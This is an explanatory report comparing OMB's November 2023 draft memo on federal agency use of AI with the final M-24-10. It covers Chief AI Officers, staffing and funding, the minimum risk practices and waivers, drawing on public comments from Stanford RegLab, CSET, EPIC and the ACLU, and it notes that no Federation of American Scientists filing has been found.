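# The Federation of American Scientists and OMB's draft memo on federal use of AI, 2023–2024

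## What did OMB propose in 2023, and what is on record of the FAS filing?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that carries out the President's policies for the internal running of the United States government. On 1 November 2023 it published a draft memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed rules for how federal agencies use AI. Each agency would have to appoint a senior official for AI and run a set of checks on any system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. OMB took public comments for about five weeks and issued the final version, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025.

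The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan science policy organisation, works on federal AI policy and has taken a public position on the finished memo. It is unconfirmed whether FAS also commented on the draft, so there is limited basis for claims about its influence on the final text.

### Why an OMB memo binds agencies

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes OMB as having three arms, for budget, management and legislative review. The article is partly an insider's account, because Sorelle Friedler worked in the White House science office under President Biden and contributed to M-24-10. On the management side, a deputy director supervises government-wide policy on procurement, information and performance measurement, and OMB regularly issues memos to carry out that policy. The memos instruct the heads of agencies and place no direct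 duties on companies or the public. OMB expressly excluded agencies' regulation of other people's AI from the draft memo.

Congress has long authorised OMB to set binding policy on how agencies manage information and information technology. Three more recent instruments called for this particular memo. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, take public input on it, and address bias and other unintended consequences. OMB had still issued no memo by 2022, when Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act. Friedler and Selbst describe this Act as essentially repeating the 2020 requirement, but adding that the guidance should draw on the principles in an executive order that President Trump had signed in December 2020. The 2022 Act also required agencies to compile yearly inventories of their AI uses.

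The third instrument was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, two days before the draft came out. In it, Biden told OMB to develop minimum risk management practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order is no longer in force, but OMB's duty to issue AI guidance did not end with it, because the two statutes did not depend on the order.

The draft's strongest provision required agencies to stop using AI that failed the minimum practices, and one commenter doubted that OMB had the statutory authority to require this. OMB answered in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), the response to comments that it published with the final memo. It cited the 2020 Act, its older powers over information technology, and a clause of the 2022 Act that lets OMB's director address any other concern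 relevant to the appropriate use of AI. That clause is broad and does not mention ending the use of AI systems, so OMB's answer depends on a generous reading of it.

Some commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals conditional on compliance. OMB declined to commit in advance to such penalties, noting that the relevant statutes and orders do not specify them. Agencies therefore had a binding duty to comply, but no stated sanction for failing to do so beyond OMB's ordinary oversight.

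### The three parts of the draft memo

The first part dealt with governance. OMB gave each agency 60 days to designate a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. Within 180 days, each agency had to publish either a plan for complying with the memo or a written statement that it neither used nor expected to use AI covered by the memo. The larger agencies, those listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, also had to set up an AI governance board that met at least quarterly. From 2024, the inventories would give more detail on uses affecting rights or safety, including the risks and how the agency was managing them.

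The part on innovation was mostly advice. Its main requirement was that the larger agencies publish an AI strategy within a year. OMB recommended that agencies remove obstacles to responsible use: too little computing power, poorly curated data, slow cybersecurity approvals, and gaps in the workforce. It also encouraged them to look for good uses of generative AI and set safeguards for it.

The longest part of the draft memo covered risk management. By 1 August 2024, agencies would have to apply minimum practices, such as an impact assessment and real-world testing, to any AI that affected rights or safety, or stop using it. OMB allowed extensions and waivers, and added recommendations on buying AI.

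The draft applied widely across the civilian government, including to independent regulatory agencies that the December 2020 order had not covered. It did not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices. Commenters objected that an agency might exempt a law enforcement or immigration system by citing a trivial national security purpose. OMB kept the exclusion because Executive Order 14110 required it, and replied that federal law limits the grounds for classifying a system as a national security system.

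### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

Two definitions determined whether the minimum practices applied to a system. According to Friedler and Selbst's summary of M-24-10, safety-impacting AI has a significant impact on human life, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets or resources. Software that helps control an electrical grid is an example. Rights-impacting AI has a significant effect on a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities, or access to resources or services, as when a system helps decide who is eligible for government benefits.

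M-24-10 does not exclude a system from its definition of AI for being technically simple or having few parameters, so an ordinary statistical model can qualify. Friedler and Selbst cite the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses a set of logistic regressions to score the health risks of veterans in its care.

OMB's draft memo listed eleven groups of purposes that it presumed to be safety-impacting and eleven that it presumed to be rights-impacting. The presumption applied wherever AI was used to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome. A CAIO could overturn it for a system only with a documented risk assessment specific to that system and its context, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Agencies still had to check every other use against the definitions of the two categories, and could add presumptions of their own.

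Six specialists in government technology thought this scope was too broad. In a letter of 30 November 2023 on the letterhead of Stanford RegLab (2023), a Stanford research group that works with agencies on data science, they warned that the category for government benefits and services could include tools that merely digitise documents or search for evidence. Duties designed for high-stakes decisions would then apply to routine office software. As an example, which they called extreme, they cited the Postal Service, which has long used software to read handwritten digits and cannot let each customer opt out before posting a letter. They asked OMB to treat AI embedded in business processes differently from AI that makes determinations.

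The draft already partly addressed the postal case, since OMB required an opt-out only "where practicable". The vagueness of "meaningfully influence" is harder to dismiss, because a cautious agency lawyer could read the phrase to cover a search tool that decides which records a claims examiner sees first. A narrower phrase would have a drawback too, since it could exclude such tools, and one that misses the decisive record can change the result of a claim.

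Other commenters proposed different structures, either an exhaustive list limited to consequential decisions or risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both, arguing that no list could cover every use across so many federal missions, that risk depends heavily on context, and that a single presumptive threshold was more streamlined than tiers. But it revised the lists and some of the wording, and moved the lists to an appendix so that it could update them more easily.

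### The consultation

In OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), a Federal Register notice of 3 November, the Federal Chief Information Officer, Clare Martorana, invited comments under docket number OMB-2023-0020. She asked eight questions, in substance these:

1. Are the role, seniority and reporting lines of CAIOs flexible and achievable enough for agencies that differ widely?
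2. What coordination mechanisms should agencies copy for AI governance, and should they create new bodies or extend existing ones?
3. How can OMB best advance responsible AI innovation?
4. How should agencies use generative AI, given adequate safeguards?
5. Which uses should OMB add to, remove from or revise in the lists of presumed rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI?
6. Are the minimum practices a suitable baseline for all agencies and all such uses, and how could OMB improve them?
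7. What materials would help agencies write the memo's requirements into contracts?
8. What should agencies make public in their yearly inventories?

None of OMB's eight questions was directly about hiring or funding, although the first mentioned budgets and existing AI talent among the ways agencies differ. Commenters could also raise anything else relevant to the memo. OMB asked them to give the number of each question they answered, so a filing that followed the instructions should show which parts of the draft its writers cared about.

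The comment period ran from 2 November to 5 December 2023. A few commenters asked for more time, but OMB refused, citing the number and detail of the comments it had already received, including some from organisations that had asked for the extension. OMB counted 208 written submissions. This number can appear as "2082" in plain-text copies of its response because the mark for footnote 2 comes right after it. In that footnote, OMB says a small number of submissions were not posted to the public docket because they contained material such as social security numbers or were withdrawn by their senders.

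### The record of an FAS comment

Scientists founded FAS in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. In a March 2025 press release, *The Federation of American Scientists Calls on OMB*, FAS describes itself as a nonprofit think tank that develops evidence-based policy. In November 2022, before OMB's draft memo appeared, FAS submitted comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, on the second draft of its AI Risk Management Framework and the first draft of the accompanying playbook. In the draft memo, OMB encouraged agencies to borrow additional practices from that framework.

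No text of an FAS comment on the draft memo has been found outside the docket, and FAS lists none in its index of public comments, *Bridging Ideas and Impact through Public Comments*. The date, signatories and subjects of any filing are therefore unknown.

The gap in the index is weak evidence that FAS did not comment on the draft. The latest entry for 2023 dates from October, before OMB published the draft, and there are no entries for 2024. But FAS did comment on AI in 2024. FAS (2026), a web page that carries several of its comments, includes one to NIST on the misuse of powerful AI models and one to OMB on agencies' handling of personal data bought from commercial sources, neither of which is in the index. The index also omits a July 2024 comment to the Department of Agriculture that FAS listed in an older version, whose newest item dates from November 2025.

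In its 2024 comment to NIST, FAS summarised its record on AI governance, mentioning its feedback on NIST's generative AI profile, its response to an earlier NIST request and its advocacy for federal AI testbeds, but not a comment on OMB's memo. The omission is another clue, but a faint one, because the summary was a short introduction written for NIST and FAS had little reason to list everything it had sent to other offices.

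The closest documented link between FAS and the consultation is the Stanford letter. One of its six signatories was Jennifer Pahlka, a former US Deputy Chief Technology Officer, whose signature block lists her as a senior fellow of both FAS and the Niskanen Center, another think tank. The six wrote "in our individual capacity", according to Stanford RegLab, so Pahlka's affiliation is not a basis for attributing their recommendations to FAS.

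Finding an FAS filing in the docket would settle whether it exists and what it asked for. It would do little to show influence, because OMB's response grouped the comments by topic and attributed them to "some commenters", "a few commenters" or "one commenter". OMB named nobody in its discussion of the memo's scope, its definitions and the CAIO's role. For example, it reported that some commenters found the definitions so broad that they covered innocuous uses, which is very close to what the Stanford letter argued, and it then adjusted the wording. It did not disclose whether it had that letter or any of the other 207 submissions in mind, or how many of them made the same point.

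Readers can still compare the draft memo with M-24-10, and OMB's explanations sometimes link a change to the comments as a whole. For instance, after commenters asked agencies to share AI code, models and data, OMB added a section requiring agencies to share custom-developed AI code, with some exceptions. Readers can also compare the final memo with FAS's documented positions. On 6 March 2025, FAS and 16 other organisations urged OMB to keep the agency inventories as detailed as they had become under M-24-10. This is good evidence of what FAS valued in the memo a year after its release, but not of what it asked OMB for in 2023.

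## What changed on Chief AI Officers, technical staff and resources?

OMB kept most of what it had proposed. The CAIO's rank, reporting line and appointment deadline stayed the same, but M-24-10 made the post easier to combine with another senior job. OMB also gave staffing a separate section and told agencies to consider using their existing resources as well as requesting more. Neither version provided funding. Comments from other organisations show what they asked OMB to do, but there is no FAS filing to show what FAS wanted.

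### The post of Chief AI Officer

OMB's draft memo required the larger agencies to appoint a CAIO from the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers, or from a specialist post of equivalent rank. Smaller agencies needed someone at GS-15, the highest grade of the general civil service pay scale, or above. M-24-10 kept these ranks. Neither version named the official to whom a CAIO must report. Both asked only that the CAIO be senior enough to deal regularly with other leaders, including the deputy secretary.

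The letter from Stanford RegLab supported the new post but warned that CAIOs would need "resources, authority, and people" as well as a title. It also asked for flexibility on the 60-day deadline, since some agencies might struggle to find and bring in a suitable person in time. OMB kept the deadline, which it attributed to Executive Order 14110. It added only that agencies had to report a vacancy, as well as a change of officer, within 30 days.

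Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2023) called the range of duties in the draft "vast" and doubted that one person or a small team could cover it. OMB then lengthened the list from 16 items to 21 in M-24-10. It added work on oversight processes, equity in AI governance, and the release of AI code and data. It also split advising on money and staff into two separate duties.

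CSET was also concerned that CAIOs had no clear authority over budgets or approvals. It asked OMB to involve them in capital planning, the process by which agencies select and review their larger investments, and to consider letting them approve new AI projects. M-24-10 only partly met these requests. The CAIO works with the chief financial officer on the cost of carrying out the memo and recommends investment priorities, but has no general power to approve spending. The CAIO's strongest powers concern risk and include waiving some of the minimum practices.

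The draft made CAIOs responsible, with other officials, for "ensuring" that their agency did not use non-compliant AI. In M-24-10, OMB changed this risk duty to "establishing controls to ensure" this, which is more achievable for someone who does not run the offices that use the systems.

### Qualifications and double posts

Both versions let an agency appoint an existing official with significant AI expertise as Chief AI Officer (CAIO). Martorana and Stosz (2023) explained the reasoning in *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know*, six days after the comment period closed. Conrad Stosz was director of AI under Martorana, the Federal Chief Information Officer. They wrote that many teams already had the authority, resources and expertise for the CAIO's work, and that the new officer would fill the gaps, for example by reducing algorithmic discrimination and setting up ways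 for people to appeal harms caused by government AI.

CSET wanted OMB to bar Chief AI Officers at the larger agencies from holding a second post, at least a major one such as chief technology officer or chief information officer. Other commenters would have accepted dual roles temporarily, until agencies could create AI offices with a dedicated head.

OMB instead loosened its requirement. The draft said that managing AI must be the CAIO's "primary role" at a larger agency. A serving chief technology officer could hardly meet that requirement as written, although OMB named that post as suitable. M-24-10 requires only that managing AI be "a primary role", and OMB added chief information officers to its list of possible CAIOs. It also specified that the role must concern AI itself, not data or IT in general. This gives some protection against a chief information officer treating AI as a small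 part of the existing job, but it does not require the CAIO to spend any particular share of working time on AI.

Some commenters asked for a list of required education and technical experience. Others wanted CAIOs at agencies with a large law enforcement role to have expertise in civil rights, digital safety and the ethics of technology. OMB adopted neither proposal. It replied that agencies differ in size, mission, budget and expertise, and that it wanted guidance that would work across the government. It added that the memo recommends, and sometimes requires, consulting experts inside and outside the agency.

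This is a good reason not to require the same credentials at a small commission as at the Department of Defense. It is a weaker answer to CSET, whose proposal applied only to the larger agencies. OMB already had separate rules for those agencies on the CAIO's rank and role, so it could have added one on CAIOs holding a second post without affecting other agencies.

### Governance boards

Under both versions, the deputy secretary would chair a larger agency's AI governance board, with the CAIO as vice-chair. Agencies could use an existing body if it met the requirements. CSET had recommended this, arguing that new bodies would add to the administrative burden and delay results. *The White House wants US government agencies to hire a chief artificial intelligence officer*, an ITPro news report on the final memo, listed the departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development,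 and State as already having boards. The others had until 27 May 2024 to set them up.

OMB cut the minimum number of board meetings from four a year to two and specified that the full board, including the deputy secretary, must attend them. It added legal officials to the required membership and dropped the separate mention of risk management officials, but kept privacy, civil rights and cybersecurity officials.

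Stanford RegLab had asked OMB to let outside experts sit on the boards, because agencies lacked expertise in subjects such as generative AI and it was unclear how quickly the hiring drive would supply it. M-24-10 encourages boards to consult outside experts but does not provide for them to join. OMB linked this addition to comments about diversity and labour relations, so the Stanford letter was at most one influence among several.

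In its answers to comments on agency governance, OMB did not explain why it reduced the number of meetings. The change may have come from within government. Martorana and Stosz had written that OMB would show the next draft to the interagency council on AI before issuing the final version, which gave agencies a chance to ask for lighter duties. OMB's published response covers only the public comments, so such a request would not appear there.

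### Hiring and training

In its draft, OMB recommended that agencies fill workforce gaps by using special hiring and retention powers, writing descriptive job titles, and testing applicants' skills. It also wanted agencies to train existing employees, including those whose work AI would affect.

In M-24-10's separate section on AI talent, OMB kept most of the earlier advice and added that agencies should follow a forthcoming hiring playbook from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. It also recommended that each agency name an AI Talent Lead to track AI hiring, report to the agency's leaders, and send data on needs and progress to OMB and OPM.

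These provisions use "should", so they are recommendations. The section on AI strategies is firmer. It required the larger agencies to assess their AI workforce and publish a plan to recruit, train and retain the people they need. The draft already included this requirement, which an agency could meet by publishing a good plan without hiring anyone.

CSET had urged OMB to prioritise hiring, retraining and career tracks, warning that federal AI efforts might falter without the people to carry them out. It also stressed the need for non-technical staff, such as contracting officers and product managers. The draft already mentioned contracting officials. M-24-10 has a longer list that includes product managers, economists and human resource specialists. The addition of product managers matches CSET's comment, but OMB did not say what prompted it.

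Executive Order 14110 had also ordered a government-wide "talent surge" to speed up hiring of AI specialists and the staff who support their work. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force ran this effort. It included representatives of the personnel office, the General Services Administration's technology service, and the councils of chief data officers and CAIOs, according to its *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024), sent to President Biden on 26 April 2024. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, found that by June 2024 the White House science office and OMB had identified priority areas for AI talent and ways to hire faster.

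*Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, the task force's report, says that AI job applications to the surge's technology hiring programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order, compared with previous periods. From January to March 2024, applications for AI and related roles were double those in similar periods of 2022 and 2023. These figures do not show how many people the agencies hired.

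Stanford RegLab welcomed the hiring surge but wanted equal attention to training existing civil servants. It also recommended partnerships with universities, citing the University of Chicago's work with the Environmental Protection Agency on inspections and its own work with the Department of Labor on benefits. The lab had an interest in this recommendation because it was already such a partner. OMB kept its language encouraging training and said in its response that it supported the idea, but the talent section of M-24-10 does not mention university partnerships.

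### In-house work and contractors

Some commenters feared that OMB's enthusiasm for AI would lead to widespread outsourcing. They asked for a presumption that government employees would design, develop, test and operate AI whenever feasible. OMB refused, calling it "impractical and intrusive" to set such a broad rule when agencies' uses of AI varied so much. It pointed instead to the advice on filling workforce gaps and to the talent surge.

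Stanford RegLab shared the concern about outsourcing but did not ask for a presumption. It hoped that most new resources would go to internal talent. It argued that an agency without its own staff would rely on vendors for core modernisation and lack people who knew the work well enough to design, pilot and evaluate new systems. A lack of such staff also makes risk management harder, because an agency that buys a system still needs someone who can tell whether the vendor's tests are any good.

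OMB's objection has some merit, since a small agency may have no sensible alternative to buying a finished product. But the proposal applied only where in-house work was feasible, which would have exempted many such cases. The shortage of staff was probably the larger obstacle, because an agency without engineers could have called in-house work infeasible and hired a contractor anyway. CSET expected agencies to depend on contractors in the short term and asked for guidance on reassigning those under existing contracts.

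### Money

The draft required agency heads to consider the money, people, information and infrastructure they needed, "including providing or requesting resources via the budget process". M-24-10 changed this to "prioritizing current resources or requesting additional resources via the budget process, as needed". The new wording is more explicit that an agency might have to divert funds from other work. OMB also added the annual budget process to the section on AI strategies, as a way to plan future investment.

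Neither text provides money, which only Congress can appropriate. Martorana and Stosz's guide to the draft answered a question about resources by listing tools and guidelines from NIST, further help with procurement, a method for tracking agencies' progress with AI, and the talent surge, but it did not mention funding. CSET suspected that agencies would have to move money or drop other work to meet the deadlines, and the final wording on "current resources" is consistent with that.

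EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) made the most direct argument about funding. EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group in Washington, said that before agencies can use an AI system safely, they have to learn what data it needs and how it produces its outputs, train employees, test it in realistic settings, and plan for continued oversight. EPIC praised the draft's budget language but doubted that agencies would spend enough. As a precedent, it cited the privacy impact assessments that Congress required in 2002, which it said the FBI, the Census Bureau and the Postal Service had failed to complete and publish when required.

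EPIC therefore asked OMB to consider making budget approvals and funding recommendations conditional on compliance. Agencies would also have to document that they were spending the dedicated funds "directly and solely" on AI risk management. OMB's summary of the comments describes this proposal in almost the same words, including "directly and solely", which is strong evidence that OMB was referring to EPIC's text or one copied from it.

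OMB declined and left enforcement to its ordinary oversight. There is reason to doubt that this oversight would be enough, since EPIC's precedent shows that agencies can neglect even a statutory duty. The precedent does not show that a lack of money caused those failures. The proposed remedy could also have backfired, because cutting a lagging agency's budget might have left it with less for testing and staff.

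As a milder form of pressure, CSET proposed that agencies publish the cost of each AI use and the staff and contractors involved, so the public could compare spending with results. M-24-10 does not require these details in the inventories, although OMB left the full inventory instructions for a later document.

### Shared templates and testing resources

OMB did more to reduce the burden of compliance. Many commenters wanted agencies to carry out the risk practices consistently and without repeating each other's work. One idea was a common form that a vendor could fill in once and any agency would accept. In response, OMB added a section to M-24-10 on coordination through the interagency council of CAIOs. It committed to promoting shared templates through the council and to sharing lessons learned and technical resources for testing, monitoring and evaluation. GAO found that OMB had convened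 the council by June 2024.

OMB rejected commenters' suggestion to add the AI requirements to FedRAMP, a programme that lets agencies reuse a standard security assessment of a cloud service. It reasoned that the risks of AI depend on how an agency uses it. Its example was software that summarises text, which needs very different tests for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications. Shared templates could therefore save some paperwork for an agency adopting a system that another had already approved, but it would still need people to test the system in its own setting.

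| Subject | Draft memo | M-24-10 | OMB's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIO appointment | Within 60 days | Same | Executive Order 14110 requires it |
| CAIO's role at larger agencies | AI is "primary role"; existing officials eligible | AI is "a primary role"; chief information officers named as eligible | Agencies vary too much for stricter rules on qualifications or double posts |
| Governance boards | Meet at least quarterly | Meet at least twice a year | None in its answers on governance |
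| Hiring and training | Advice on recruitment and training | Fuller advice, plus AI Talent Leads | Supports training and builds on the talent surge |
| In-house work | No presumption | Same | A general rule would be "impractical and intrusive" |
| Funding | Provide or request resources | Prioritise current resources or request more | None for the new wording |
| Budget penalties | None | Same | Not necessary or appropriate to commit in advance |
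| Shared resources | No section on shared compliance tools | Council shares templates and testing resources | Efficiency and consistency |

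## What changed in the rules for evaluating AI that affects rights or safety?

OMB kept its draft's central rule that agencies had to apply the minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. The practices changed less than the conditions for applying them. The final memo, M-24-10, has a narrower definition of rights-impacting AI and more exceptions to the right to opt out, but it requires agencies to disclose more about the exemptions they grant.

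### Which systems the practices cover

The draft classified AI as rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or access to services. In the final memo, M-24-10, OMB changed this to "a principal basis" and required that the decision concern a specific person or entity. OMB also replaced "meaningfully influence" with "significantly influence" in the test for uses presumed to affect rights or safety, and limited the presumption about government benefits to "critical" resources and services.

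Stanford RegLab had asked for nearly the same three changes, suggesting the terms "the principal basis", "substantially influence" and "significant" benefits. OMB did not credit any commenter with the wording.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had urged OMB not to narrow the scope. ACLU (2023) gave the example of software that influences a decision without making it, by scoring college students' risk of academic failure. An adviser still decides what to recommend, but the score can shape the adviser's view of the student beforehand. M-24-10 could exclude such a tool if the adviser gives more weight to other evidence.

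OMB also dropped the definition's reference to effects on communities. Crime forecasting is on the list of uses presumed to affect rights or safety, but a CAIO could now argue that a forecast about a neighbourhood does not lead to a decision about any specific person.

OMB lengthened each list of presumed uses from 11 groups to 14 when it moved them to the appendix. The additions include detecting weapons, summoning emergency services, and copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. OMB removed responses to insider threats. When choosing what to add, OMB considered whether federal agencies were likely to use AI that way, whether the use was specific enough for risk measures to work, and whether the lists already covered it. Friedler and Selbst note that the lists also helped give agencies a common understanding of which systems mattered most.

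The draft already had an entry for facial and iris matching by law enforcement. In response to concerns about the reliability and fairness of facial recognition, OMB broadened that entry to include other biometric identification, such as matching fingerprints or a person's walk. It added a separate entry for one-to-many identification in public places, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. It also advised agencies buying these systems to check that the data behind them was collected lawfully and to ask for evidence of accuracy.

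The text summariser in OMB's FedRAMP example illustrates these changes. A version for news articles would usually fall outside the minimum practices, because nobody's benefits depend on it. A version for veterans' benefit applications could fall under the presumption in both texts, but under M-24-10 a CAIO has a stronger case for exempting it if claims examiners still read the whole file. If they decide mainly from the summary, the agency must follow all the practices for rights-impacting AI.

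### Practices for all covered systems

The draft had eight practices that applied to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI. M-24-10 has nine, because OMB split one of them in two.

An agency starts with an impact assessment, which documents the system's purpose, expected benefit and risks, and the quality of its data. For the veterans' summariser, the benefit might be shorter waits, and one risk is that it omits a medical record that supports the claim. In both versions, OMB tells agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks. If an agency cannot quantify the benefit, OMB now asks it to show that AI is better suited to the task than the alternatives, whereas in the draft OMB asked it to show that AI was "a good fit".

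Some commenters argued that agencies could not document the training data of very large models, and that trying to do so might expose vendors' trade secrets. OMB replied that its request for "sufficient descriptive information" already allowed summaries. OMB kept vendors' data in the assessment because flawed training data affects how a system performs later, but it dropped the draft's item on measuring errors in the data, including those from training on AI-generated text.

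The next step is testing under conditions as close as possible to real use. For the summariser, this would mean giving it real applications and observing the examiners who will rely on it. The draft asked agencies to demonstrate the benefits "to the extent practicable", and OMB removed that qualifier. OMB also specified that when a vendor withholds its code, model or data, the agency must test the system from outside, for instance by submitting queries and checking the outputs.

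Stanford RegLab and the ACLU supported real-world testing. Stanford RegLab said that people may rely too much on AI, ignore it or overrule it, and that only tests in real settings show how it affects decisions. It described a randomised comparison involving claims examiners at the Department of Labor. The ACLU cited an independent analysis which found that a lending model charged higher rates and fees to borrowers who had attended historically Black colleges.

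The requirement for independent evaluation barely changed. The evaluator can be the CAIO, an oversight board or another office in the same agency, as long as it was not directly involved in developing the system. It must review at least the impact assessment and the test results, but it does not have to run its own tests. The ACLU praised this requirement, although it is weaker than the outside scrutiny in the ACLU's lending example.

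Once a system is in use, the agency has to monitor it. The draft combined this with periodic human review, and OMB separated the two in the final memo. OMB explained that monitoring mainly covers technical performance, while human review assesses more broadly whether the setting, risks, benefits and agency's needs have changed. Monitoring might show that the summariser makes more mistakes after the agency introduces a new application form. In the human review, the agency would also consider whether the summariser still saves time. Both versions require this review, with fresh real-world testing, at least once a year and after significant modifications.

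OMB strengthened the wording on human oversight. In the draft, agencies "should" identify high-risk decisions and prevent AI from intervening in them without appropriate human consideration. In M-24-10, they "must" identify the decisions that need additional oversight. If a person cannot step in quickly enough, the system needs a fail-safe. Both versions also require training against automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions over contrary evidence. With the summariser, for example, an examiner might personally approve every decision but stop opening the files.

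### Further duties for rights-impacting AI

In both versions, six further practices apply to rights-impacting AI, the first of which is a check for discrimination. Some commenters warned that agencies would struggle to get the demographic data needed for this check, while others opposed collecting more of that data on privacy grounds. Stanford RegLab, which supported the checks, reported that 21 of 25 agencies that filed equity plans had noted serious data problems.

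OMB answered that it had adjusted the memo to focus on data that agencies could readily access. But the requirement itself in M-24-10 does not include this limit. Agencies must still assess whether performance differs significantly across demographic groups, so an agency without demographic data could not tell from the memo alone whether it had to collect some.

OMB also changed what happens when an agency cannot correct a disparity. The draft advised against using the system at all. M-24-10 has a stronger requirement that applies to fewer cases. The agency must stop using the system for decisions, but only if it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Stanford RegLab had wanted OMB to permit AI that reduced disparities compared with the existing process, even if some remained, but OMB did not add a general rule allowing this.

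The second practice is consulting affected groups. The draft required agencies to consider not deploying AI, or withdrawing it, if those groups gave negative feedback. Stanford RegLab feared that agencies would treat any complaint as a reason to halt. OMB clarified that agencies should stop only if they conclude, after assessing the feedback, that the AI would do more harm than good. It also allowed agencies to consult a representative group when consulting the target of an investigation would be impractical.

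Consultation may have become harder in one respect. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get OMB's approval for many surveys and forms. The draft stated that agencies could choose methods that did not need approval, as long as those methods gathered adequate input. M-24-10 only encourages agencies to ask OMB whether they need approval. Stanford RegLab had asked for clearer guidance because the approval process can slow work with users.

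The third practice, continued monitoring for discrimination, stayed much the same. The other three concern what an affected person can do:

- **Notice.** The draft called for notice, where practicable, when AI "meaningfully influences" a decision about someone. OMB removed "where practicable" but limited the duty to cases where using AI "results in" an adverse decision. If the Department of Veterans Affairs denied a claim, it might argue that the examiner, and not the summary, was responsible for the result.
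- **Appeal.** Agencies must offer human reconsideration, but M-24-10 adds "where practicable". They can use existing appeal procedures, as Stanford RegLab had requested, so the veterans' summariser would not need a separate appeal system.
- **Opt-out.** Agencies still have to offer a human alternative where practicable. OMB exempted AI used solely for fraud prevention, cybersecurity incidents or criminal investigations. It also let CAIOs waive the duty if the human alternative would be less fair or an opt-out would cause the agency "undue hardship".

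The summariser does not fit the fraud exemption, because its purpose is to help process ordinary claims. Stanford RegLab thought it made no sense to let claimants opt out of internal tools such as document summaries. Under M-24-10, an agency could still avoid offering an opt-out by showing that doing so was impracticable or by seeking a hardship waiver.

The ACLU and Stanford RegLab also disagreed about explanations. The ACLU wanted agencies to explain every adverse AI decision, because due process requires officials to give reasons. Stanford RegLab replied in effect that a judge who explains a ruling need not also explain the search algorithm that found the precedents. It added that the technical basis for explaining AI outputs was lacking. OMB removed the draft's strong encouragement to explain decisions and told agencies to follow existing legal obligations.

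### The deadline and waivers

Many commenters said the August deadline was too early, partly because OMB's separate action on buying AI was not due until September. By moving it to December, OMB roughly doubled the time between the final memo and the deadline, from four months to eight. It also changed the rules for delays and exemptions:

| Rule | Draft memo | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 |
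| Extensions | For a limited, defined period | Up to one year, with no renewal |
| Length of waivers | As long as the AI is in use, with reassessment after significant changes | CAIO must certify each year that they remain valid |
| Publication of waivers | No separate public summary | Public summary of each waiver and its justification, where law and policy allow |
| Delegation | Not addressed | CAIO may not delegate the decision |

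The grounds for a waiver did not change. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The ACLU wanted OMB to define these phrases, give examples, and make clear that ordinary administrative burdens were not enough. It also proposed that waivers have time limits and be reviewed by OMB or the agency's civil rights officials.

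OMB addressed concerns about chief AI officers' discretion mainly through transparency. Transparency lets outsiders challenge a weak justification, but only after the officer has granted the waiver. Annual certification is also weaker than a time limit, since the same officer can keep renewing a waiver. In its statement on M-24-10, the ACLU welcomed the greater openness but said the remaining exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut the protections.

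### National security exceptions

The ACLU objected to excluding national security systems and to exempting intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. Like other commenters, it feared that agencies would use the national security label to shield ordinary systems. To show what was at stake, it described an algorithm that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2012 to help decide whom to detain. According to research the ACLU quoted, ICE came to use the tool to impose detention in nearly all cases.

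Executive Order 14110 required OMB to exclude national security systems, but the exemption for intelligence agencies was harder to defend. The ACLU argued that the order excluded a type of system, not whole agencies, and that OMB could therefore apply the practices to those agencies' other uses of AI.

OMB responded that the Advancing American AI Act did not cover the intelligence agencies. But OMB had also cited the AI in Government Act of 2020 and its own older powers as authority for the memo, and it did not explain why these were not enough to cover those agencies. The exemption may have been as much a policy choice as a legal necessity.

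OMB made one change that increased transparency about defence AI. The draft required the Department of Defense to give OMB totals for its covered AI uses that were not in the public inventory. The final memo, M-24-10, requires the department to publish these totals, including how many uses affect rights or safety. The totals exclude national security systems, so they do not show how often agencies classify a system as one.

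### Uniform procedures and risk tiers

Stanford RegLab had the opposite concern, that the practices would obstruct useful and fairly harmless systems. Its examples of "government benefits or services" ranged from campsite permits to unemployment insurance, which receives more than 200,000 applications a week. RegLab argued that delaying better technology also harms people. Before the pandemic, states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the figure fell below 60% when applications surged.

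The draft let CAIOs exempt low-risk systems. Stanford RegLab wanted such exemptions but doubted that CAIOs would grant them often. An official who grants an exemption risks criticism if something goes wrong, so it is safer to leave the full procedures in place. M-24-10 now requires CAIOs to publish and certify their waivers and their decisions to exempt systems from the presumption. This openness reassured the ACLU, but it may make CAIOs even less willing to grant exemptions.

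OMB answered part of this criticism by narrowing its definitions and accepting existing appeals processes. It rejected an exhaustive list of uses and certification through FedRAMP, and it kept a single threshold instead of risk tiers. Agencies can still adjust the depth of an assessment or test to the system, but they must apply all the practices to a rights-impacting tool unless an exception or waiver applies. Tiers could have reduced the work for a low-risk summariser, but agencies would have had to agree on its tier.

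### Prohibited uses

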